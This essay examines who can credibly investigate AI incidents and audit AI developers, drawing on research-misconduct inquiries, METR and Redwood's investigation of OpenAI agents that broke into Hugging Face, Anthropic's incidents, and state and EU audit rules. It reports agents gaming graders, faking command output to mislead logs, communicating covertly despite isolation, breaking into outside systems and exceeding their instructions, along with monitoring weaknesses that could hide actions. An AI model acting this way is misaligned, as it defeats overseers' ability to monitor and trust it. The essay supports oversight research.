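The summer pilot at OpenAI produced the clearest results. The two researchers found several new weaknesses in the monitoring system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their user's full permissions. Prompting a public model could not have revealed most of this. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks on similar work at Anthropic and also found new weaknesses.

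OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it actually uses, but METR and Redwood say they have not verified the fixes. Their findings are strong evidence that the monitoring system had serious flaws in July, partly because OpenAI had no reason to let the evaluators exaggerate. Only OpenAI claims that the system is now sound, and a second visit of a few days could have tested that claim.

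EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and the report may simply describe the terms that Apollo published in November. If the limits do prevent a definitive finding, Apollo can say publicly which of its four claims it could not assess, and readers should then treat those claims as untested.

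## Who can credibly investigate suspected misconduct or an AI incident?

An evaluator who cannot test a safety claim can say so and leave the question open, but someone investigating suspected misconduct or an AI incident has to find out what people or AI systems did on a particular occasion and what they knew at the time. Repeating an experiment rarely shows this. Other laboratories failed to confirm both OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos and Ranga Dias's superconductor. The OPERA physicists had made an honest mistake, but investigators needed records and witnesses to show that Dias had committed misconduct.

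The organisation under investigation usually controls the records and employs most of the witnesses. An investigator therefore needs help from someone with the power to secure files before anyone deletes them and to make people answer questions. Employers have this power over their own staff, public funders get some of it by attaching conditions to grants, and courts can issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. Outside evaluators have no such power, so they see only what the organisation agrees to show them.

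The table compares inquiries into three cases of doubtful research.

| Inquiry | Who commissioned it | Who chose the evidence | Who testified | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Hendrik Schön, 2002 | Bell Labs | The committee, from what Schön had not deleted | Schön and his co-authors | The full report, with Schön's reply |
| Ranga Dias, three early inquiries | University of Rochester | Largely Dias | Not his students, by their account | No finding of misconduct |
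| Ranga Dias, full investigation | University of Rochester, on a federal funder's orders | Outside experts, using the laboratory's own files | People from the laboratory, including students | A short statement, then the full report through a lawsuit |
| Aidan Toner-Rodgers, 2025 | MIT | Not public | Not public | A conclusion without reasons |

### Bell Labs and the missing notebooks

Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published spectacular results on transistors and superconductors made from organic materials. In the spring of 2002, outside physicists noticed that graphs of supposedly different experiments contained identical noise, the random variation in a measurement that should never repeat. Bell Labs appointed a mostly external committee of five, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. One member worked at Bell Labs and another at a company that had split off from Bell Labs' parent,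 Lucent.

The committee asked for the raw data, but Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of the original files, which he blamed on a shortage of disk space. None of the important devices still worked. The committee then examined the processed data behind his published graphs and found that he had presented the same data as results from different experiments, and curves from mathematical formulas as measurements. It found misconduct in 16 of 24 allegations. It cleared his co-authors, none of whom had witnessed the most important measurements, but questioned whether the senior co-author had been demanding enough.

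Bell Labs had a strong interest in the outcome, since Schön had brought it a great deal of prestige. But it let the committee follow the evidence, and Lucent released the whole report in September 2002, so other physicists could check the reasoning graph by graph. The missing records did not protect Schön, because the committee could treat their absence as a fact that needed explaining, whereas someone who only wanted to repeat the experiments would have lacked information.

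### Why Rochester cleared Dias three times

Under American rules on research misconduct, an inquiry is a preliminary look at whether an allegation deserves a full investigation. The University of Rochester held three inquiries into an earlier paper by Dias, published in 2020, which claimed room-temperature superconductivity in a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen. Each time, the university decided that a full investigation was unnecessary.

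The inquiries failed mainly because they treated a question about conduct as a technical dispute. Critics had said that the published curves looked wrong, and the reviewers considered whether Dias's explanation was plausible. They worked largely from material that Dias himself had provided, so any errors in it could carry over into their findings. Nobody secured the laboratory's computers to check that material against the original measurements.

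The inquiries also missed the people most likely to know what had happened. Dias's graduate students told *Nature*'s news team that the university had not interviewed them. They had worked beside Dias and could have told an investigator which measurements they had seen him make and which computer held which file.

The investigation that found misconduct began only after the US National Science Foundation, which had given Dias a grant, ordered it in 2023. Rochester appointed three physicists from outside the university. They had access to hard drives, emails and notebooks, interviewed people from the laboratory, and compared the original files with what Dias had presented. They examined 16 allegations and found in every case that he had probably committed misconduct.

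The outsiders helped, but the files and the witnesses probably mattered more. Three outside physicists given only Dias's version of the data might well have cleared him a fourth time, much as Russell Hemley's group supported Dias's later claim after measuring material from his laboratory.

Several of the students were among the eight authors who asked *Nature* to retract the lutetium paper, and those who spoke to the journal's reporters did so anonymously because they feared for their careers. A doctoral student depends on a supervisor for a salary, a degree and references, so asking students what they know is much better than waiting for them to come forward.

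Rochester announced the result in 2024 but did not publish the report. It became public because Dias had sued the university and the report ended up in the court file.

### MIT's unexplained conclusion

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large American company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 of its materials scientists. He reported that with the tool they discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the work. In January 2025 a computer scientist brought them questions about the paper, and they took their concerns to MIT.

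After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. It said the author was no longer at MIT. It gave no reasons, citing student privacy law and its own policies.

MIT's conclusion is fairly credible because the university had nothing to gain from disowning a celebrated paper that its own professors had endorsed. For the same reason, Rochester's finding against Dias deserves much more weight than its three decisions clearing him. But nobody outside MIT can tell whether the reviewers contacted the company or exactly what was wrong with the data. MIT has not publicly said that the student invented the data. The secrecy protects the student's privacy, but it also keeps other economists from learning which warning signs they missed.

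### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. It set the period they would examine and agreed with them on seven questions about that behaviour.

The three investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models to read the evidence. This was worth about $400,000, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Free usage is a weaker incentive than a fee because it can't pay anyone's salary, but it made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for how much they could analyse. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 400 million. Without the increase, they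 would have analysed far less in six days.

OpenAI also chose the first batch of evidence. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which are logs of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down beforehand. Staff had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample over-represents the attackers and provides little information about agents that did something else. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the set together and reported that it seemed incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and shared a second set of 1,196, which staff had selected with a simple search for agents that used a particular message board. The two sets overlapped, so the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all.

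METR then tested the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Rochester's early reviewers never did a comparable check, and OpenAI deserves credit for providing the material that made METR's possible.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, which the benchmark's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of its targets. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts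 and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers.

The investigators could reach this finding about motive only because they had the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, despite their efforts to disguise the cheating.

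### Suspects with access to the evidence

In more than 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also tried to tamper with the record by faking the output of a command, so that the log showed one action while the agent performed another. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They saw no sign that an agent had altered a transcript afterwards, but could not rule it out.

The message board raised a similar doubt. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on computers that ran the software behind the board. OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, so the agents could probably have deleted or edited messages before then. METR thought they were unlikely to have done so, partly because they had little reason to.

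The choice of analyst was also awkward, because the AI agents that read most of the material were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. One attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the behaviour, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. The investigators found no evidence that Sol lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A model from another company would have had less in common with the attacking agents, and human readers even less, but people could not have read all the material in the time available.

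Shortly before the team's first visit, METR listed what a thorough incident investigation needs. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the team had at OpenAI.

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Sol only. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind about 95% of the activity |
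| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, because events in training were out of scope |

OpenAI had a good safety reason to block access to the internal model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. But nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way again in a similar situation.

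### What the investigators could not ask

The agreement covered the agents' conduct but not the company's. On 26 June, agents had full administrator access to the package store and were already using it to leave each other messages. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software and, on 7 July, approved new experiments. By the next day, agents were communicating through the store again.

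An inquiry into OpenAI's conduct would start by asking who approved the restart, what they knew about the June messages, and whether anyone objected. METR and Redwood could not pursue these questions because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. For events between 26 June and 6 July, they saw only one transcript and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical step.

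OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. They stated at the top of the published version that, apart from marked redactions, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful, and MIT did not offer a similar one.

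OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time. The two reports provide limited confirmation of each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' work, and the outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. The outside report is good evidence about what the agents did and why, but the public has little more than OpenAI's own account for judging whether OpenAI was careless.

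### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. A misconfiguration in the tests gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Anthropic found the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts.

That search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, which had occurred in January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Preparing for the outside inquiry therefore helped produce a finding before METR had reported anything. Anthropic itself disclosed the case.

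It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is mildly reassuring, because a search with only a 50% chance of catching any given incident would catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). But all four occurred in tests built by one outside partner and were alike, so this is weaker evidence that the search would catch a different sort of misbehaviour. Claude was also reviewing other versions of Claude, which is the same weakness as using Sol at OpenAI.

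METR's agreement with Anthropic was better than its first one with OpenAI. Anthropic gave METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the incident period, and let its employees share confidential information with METR. The initial term was eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that an extension needs mutual consent, so Anthropic could end the inquiry by declining to extend the agreement.

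If the eight weeks ran from the announcement on 9 September, they ended in early November. No findings from the incident inquiry seem to have appeared by early December. The report METR published about Anthropic on 5 November was the separate study of research acceleration, according to The Indian Express. A delay would not be surprising, because METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and was also negotiating or carrying out assessments at both companies that autumn.

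A fifth case divided the work differently. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions in nine of 43 test runs and had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report on AISI's website. Anthropic does not control AISI, but AISI had deliberately switched on internet access in those tests, so it had some reason to blame the model, while Anthropic had some reason to blame the test. Readers can be fairly confident about what happened where two parties with opposite interests agree.

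### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face incident. Jasmine Wang had helped popularise "pacing", which means slowing development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

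OpenAI said it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said its internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described in a public letter. The company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

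CNBC reported that Balesni and Korbak both believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote in a post that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies. Korbak wrote in his own post that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.

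Korbak, however, believes the real reason he was fired was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang's case had no obvious connection to evaluators. She wrote that the company had fired her for opening an executive's email, and that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get that access removed.

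The public does not know what information the three shared or opened, which rules covered it, or whether METR received anything it should not have. KJZZ reports that METR declined to comment. METR could presumably say what Korbak told it, but it has confidentiality duties to OpenAI and needs the company's permission for its next assessment, so its refusal to comment is not evidence for either side.

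OpenAI commissioned the investigation of its own staff, chose the evidence and published only the conclusion. MIT investigated its student in much the same way, but its conclusion embarrassed the university. OpenAI's conclusion led to the removal of three people who had criticised the company, so its word should carry less weight without supporting evidence. The accusation may still be true, and employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public.

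In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most outsiders who commented sided with the researchers. He cites earlier disputes, including one with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says that OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. That record is a reason to doubt OpenAI, but it doesn't show what Korbak sent to METR. OpenAI also said that it strongly agreed with the letter's requests, such as keeping its promise to bring in outside assessors. thezvi is right that this statement is almost worthless as evidence, because the company would have made it whether or not it meant it.

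Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The November agreement with METR, though narrow, suggests that OpenAI has not done so so far. But according to thezvi, all three former employees said the terms of the November agreements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

### Why the investigator needs protected witnesses

The dismissals probably made the next investigation harder, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. CNBC quotes this from his post, so it is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but such fears can keep employees quiet even if they are unfounded.

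Fear among employees could greatly reduce what an investigator learns. Suppose five employees know that a manager ignored a warning, and each has a 30% chance of telling an investigator. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 5%, that figure drops to about 23%. These numbers are invented, and the real figure could be lower because frightened colleagues tend to stay silent together. If nobody discloses the warning, the investigator's report cannot mention it, so readers cannot tell from the report whether fear kept employees silent.

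Protecting insiders is part of an investigator's independence, as well as a matter of fairness to staff. Even if METR refuses OpenAI's money, uses its own people and writes its own conclusions, OpenAI still influences what METR finds out if it can punish those who talk to METR. Full access to the files would reduce this problem, but somebody usually has to point out which of several hundred million files to open.

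The company also has a legitimate interest in secrecy. An employee could use an inquiry as cover for passing secrets to a future employer, and a firm that could never dismiss a witness would have trouble protecting its secrets. A workable rule would protect what employees tell named investigators about the matter under investigation and leave ordinary confidentiality in force for everything else. The investigators would have to keep genuine secrets confidential, as METR's confidentiality levels already require.

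In a letter that thezvi quotes, the three researchers asked for part of this. They urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic did this for one inquiry by permitting staff to share confidential information with METR. Neither arrangement would help an employee whose company gave some other reason for dismissing them. To address that, someone outside the company would have to review any dismissal of a witness during or soon after an inquiry.

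The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes, has stronger tools, including the power to subpoena records and witnesses. It lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but its own staff do the analysis and write the conclusions. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives people one less reason to stay silent. In the OpenAI investigation, the company contributed the expertise and also decided which questions the investigators could ask.

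## What do laws and official codes count as independent?

The National Transportation Safety Board can demand records because Congress gave it that power, and only a legislature could give AI investigators a similar power. Several American states passed laws about outside checks on AI in 2026, but these laws mostly cover auditors hired by the developer, which is a more modest kind of check. The laws list ties that would disqualify an auditor, and all but one let developers go without one.

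The table compares four of these laws with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. "Unclear" marks points that published summaries of the Connecticut law leave open.

| Law or code | Who must undergo a check | Ties that disqualify the assessor | Who chooses and pays | Who receives the report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A financial interest of either party in the other | The developer | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | Yearly from January 2028 |
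| California SB 813 | Nobody | Operational or management dependence, or control over the conclusions | Any company that wants an assessment, at market rates | No rule | The state must publish its criteria by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Any interest likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, job talks during the audit, recent work for the company on the same subject | Usually the audited company | The audited company | January 2029 |
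| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Unclear | The state approves up to five assessors; payment unclear | Unclear | Passed in May 2026 as a pilot |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models, with two exceptions | Financial, operational or management dependence, or control over the conclusions | The developer | The EU's AI Office, through the developer | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

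### A compulsory audit in Illinois

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the yearly audit the Illinois law's most significant departure from the earlier laws of California and New York. Those laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties, but not to hire an auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows a developer to pay its auditor but prohibits fees that depend on the results. It also prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would therefore prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, but not OpenAI.

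Accenture is a harder case. The act does not define "financial interest", and if courts take it to mean only ownership, Accenture could audit Anthropic while helping to sell Claude. The ban covers the auditing organisation but does not clearly cover its staff, whose conflicts of interest need only be disclosed in the report. The audit rules do not stop one firm from auditing the same developer for twenty years, or its lead auditor from joining that developer a week after signing the report.

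The audit also covers only compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A framework is the developer's own document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds, so a company that sets a lax one and keeps to it should pass. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of check confirmation, and the auditor has no duty to test a model.

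The auditor will still check whether the developer does what it promised, which none of OpenAI's four embedded assessments does. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given the responsible senior staff real authority. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

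The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can ask for access, but the developer may still redact what they see. The audit rules give the state no right to an unredacted report, though legislators evidently thought it might obtain one, because a separate clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. The developer must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as secrecy permits, but it does not have to give the auditor the right METR has at Anthropic to dispute redactions publicly.

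### California's designations and its register

California's SB 813 requires a state agency to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The final text (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lists independence among the criteria the agency must consider. An IVO should not depend on the assessed company for its operations or management, and the company should not control the IVO's conclusions. The IVO may accept payment from the company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading report.

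No company has to use an IVO. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found, so the state may learn nothing about the models.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person could show otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer a lenient certifier, which was the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case. Removing the presumption weakened developers' incentive to find a lenient assessor, but also their incentive to hire one at all. Connecticut seems to have kept some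 incentive to seek verification. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies verified under its pilot can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, and that the state itself sets the risk standards its assessors apply.

The companion law, AB 1405, has the strictest rules on ties between auditors and the companies they audit. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law must register. The text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from evaluating systems they helped to design or operate, and from seeking or negotiating a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who worked in a material role at the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may not join the audit team.

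These rules would cover cases that AEF-1's specific questions miss. If the November assessment had been an audit of this kind, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job at Anthropic at the time would have had to stop either the talks or the work. It probably was not, since METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, not whether the company had the controls that state law requires. The strictest definition of independence in American AI law therefore does not cover most of the evaluations that the public now hears about.

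AB 1405 also has gaps. Earlier drafts barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from negotiating a job there during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the new ones. To register, auditors must submit paperwork, including a description of their services of up to 500 words, but they don't have to show that they are competent. The state must announce that registration is not an endorsement.

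### Europe's two exceptions

The EU's code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the risk concerned, skill in testing models and adequate security. They must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The code does not forbid developers from paying evaluators, and it does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent.

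A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. This avoids re-examining minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself, relying mainly on its own tests.

The other exception applies when the developer has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The shortage may well be real in a field with a few dozen organisations, but the developer also sets the terms. If it allows four days for a test that needs 20 days, serious evaluators may decline, and the developer could then say it had found nobody.

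The developer has to justify either exception to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do the work, and fine a developer that refuses. No American state gave its officials this power, which is close to the guaranteed access that METR lacks. The power's value will depend on whether the Commission uses it and whether it finds experts who are not already working for the developers.

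### A federal bill and a voluntary accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months, so the government would at least decide which IVOs were eligible. Another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also require an assessment twice a year and would override some state laws on AI. It would protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This immunity would stop developers from suing evaluators over unwelcome reports, but it would also protect a careless evaluator who cleared a dangerous model.

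Neither appears to have become law. MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled on 10 September, and in October Kalkar and colleagues listed the first as introduced and the second as a discussion draft. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If a federal law does pass, Illinois will let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

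President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is not a law either, and nobody can enforce it in court as a contract. However, the Federal Trade Commission has sometimes treated a company's broken public promise as deception, so breaking the accord might still carry some legal risk.

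Kalkar and colleagues object that the accord endorses the existing arrangement, in which developers choose and pay their own evaluators. The accord's three elements closely resemble the rules for financial reporting at American public companies, but those rules work as well as they do largely because they are backed by statute.

### What financial auditors may not do

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls financial auditing perhaps the closest analogy to evaluating AI. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so it has an interest in a new auditing profession. American public companies must have outside auditors examine their accounts, and until 2002 those auditors largely regulated themselves. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million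 from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The act bans an auditor from selling certain other services to a company it audits, including bookkeeping, financial software design, asset valuation, internal audit, management and legal services. Each ban stops the auditor from checking its own work or acting for the client. The auditor can still sell some other services, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves them first. An equivalent rule for AI would stop an evaluator from selling a developer safeguards that the evaluator later tests.

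Sarbanes-Oxley also limits personal ties. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to colleagues after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or a senior finance officer, the firm cannot audit that client for a year. Because the firm would lose that work, it has a reason to care where its staff go. AB 1405 covers moves in the opposite direction, from the company to the auditor.

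The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's audit committee, made up of directors who hold no management job, to hire, pay and oversee the auditor. Before the act, executives often controlled who audited their own accounts. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms and can fine or bar them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least every three years, reviewing selected audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

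In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many of the audits for looking risky, and weak evidence does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, some audits lack enough evidence despite the profession's agreed standards, licences and two decades of inspection, none of which AI evaluation has yet.

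Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the oversight board and used them to learn which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and it paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If an AI regulator recruited from evaluators and lost staff to them, its inspectors would face similar conflicts.

An American company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely, because only the partners have to rotate. Deloitte and its predecessors have audited Procter & Gamble since 1890. The company's audit committee can also replace a firm it finds too strict, although the company has to disclose the change. The European Union makes companies change firms, generally after ten years.

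This weakness could be worse for AI. An audit committee represents shareholders, who can lose money if the accounts are false, so it has some reason to want a demanding auditor. But much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the developer. A board committee like the one the accord describes would be choosing an auditor mainly to protect other people, at its own shareholders' expense.

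### Are government testers independent?

Public money pays the staff of government institutes, so the institutes do not need developers' fees. The UK's AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. Public funding makes them financially independent of developers by IEEE's standards, and no developer can give their managers orders.

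They are weaker on access. Both have relied on voluntary agreements to test models before release, so a developer can offer less testing time, withhold a model or stop cooperating. An institute that wants early access to the next model has much the same reason as METR to avoid conflict with the developer. But it can exert pressure in other ways, since few companies want to offend a government that might regulate them or buy from them.

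Governments also want services and investment from AI companies. In 2025 the British department that houses AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services, and it also hoped for investment. This does not show that anyone has softened a test result. But a minister who has just welcomed a company's investment may be reluctant to publish a report that its model is dangerous, and no statute protects AISI from pressure by the minister.

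CAISI's position is more openly political. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and gave it a remit that included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. That September, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The commerce secretary said the result demonstrated American dominance.

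CAISI's result on DeepSeek may be correct. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so other laboratories can rerun the tests, and they should rely on those reruns more than on CAISI's neutrality. An unfavourable CAISI report on an American model would be more persuasive, because it would go against the department's interest. A favourable report on an unreleased American model would be the hardest to rely on, because outsiders could not repeat the test and both the developer and the government would welcome the result.

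Developers don't pay government testers, but the testers need developers' permission to test, and some are freer from ministers' control than others. They could be a valuable second check alongside a private evaluator, because the two depend on different people.

### Should the mandate wait for the standards?

According to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, the bill for California's register, "premature". It argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a register without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The same objection applies to most of these laws. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it had an interest in delay.

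People who favour outside checks share the worry, though. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a mandate without well-designed institutions is open to capture, where an industry comes to control its overseers. If the law requires an audit but nobody has defined a good one, developers will tend to hire firms that ask for little, and firms will compete by asking for less. A short checklist may become accepted practice before anyone writes a standard, and whoever writes the standard may then copy it. SB 813 adds another route to capture, because the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the subject best but whose employers would be affected by the result.

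Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that customers looking for an auditor "can't really tell who's legitimate". He would first build a system of accreditation, in which an outside body checks auditors' competence and can withdraw its approval. Brown's firm would presumably benefit from a scheme that kept out weaker rivals. Rumman Chowdhury, another evaluator whom Fathom quotes at length, co-wrote Kalkar and colleagues' paper, so the two sources are not entirely separate.

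The argument against waiting is that standards rarely come before legal requirements. Congress required public companies to file audited accounts in the 1930s. The accountants' first committee with a mandate to write standards began issuing them in 1939, and the oversight board followed in 2002. Auditors learned how to do a good audit partly by doing audits, and Congress learned from their failures which rules were missing. If legislators had waited for a mature profession, investors would have had only the companies' word. An advocate from the Transparency Coalition made a modest version of this argument at the California hearing, where he called the register "a good first step".

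But that history includes Enron, and an AI catastrophe that revealed a missing rule might do much more harm. An unreliable audit can also be worse than none if people trust it. It is better to require audits early and limit what auditors may claim. Kalkar and colleagues suggest approving assessors at first on criteria that can already be verified, such as expertise, security and control of conflicts of interest, and adding requirements as testing methods mature. They would also let an assessor conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass by withholding it.

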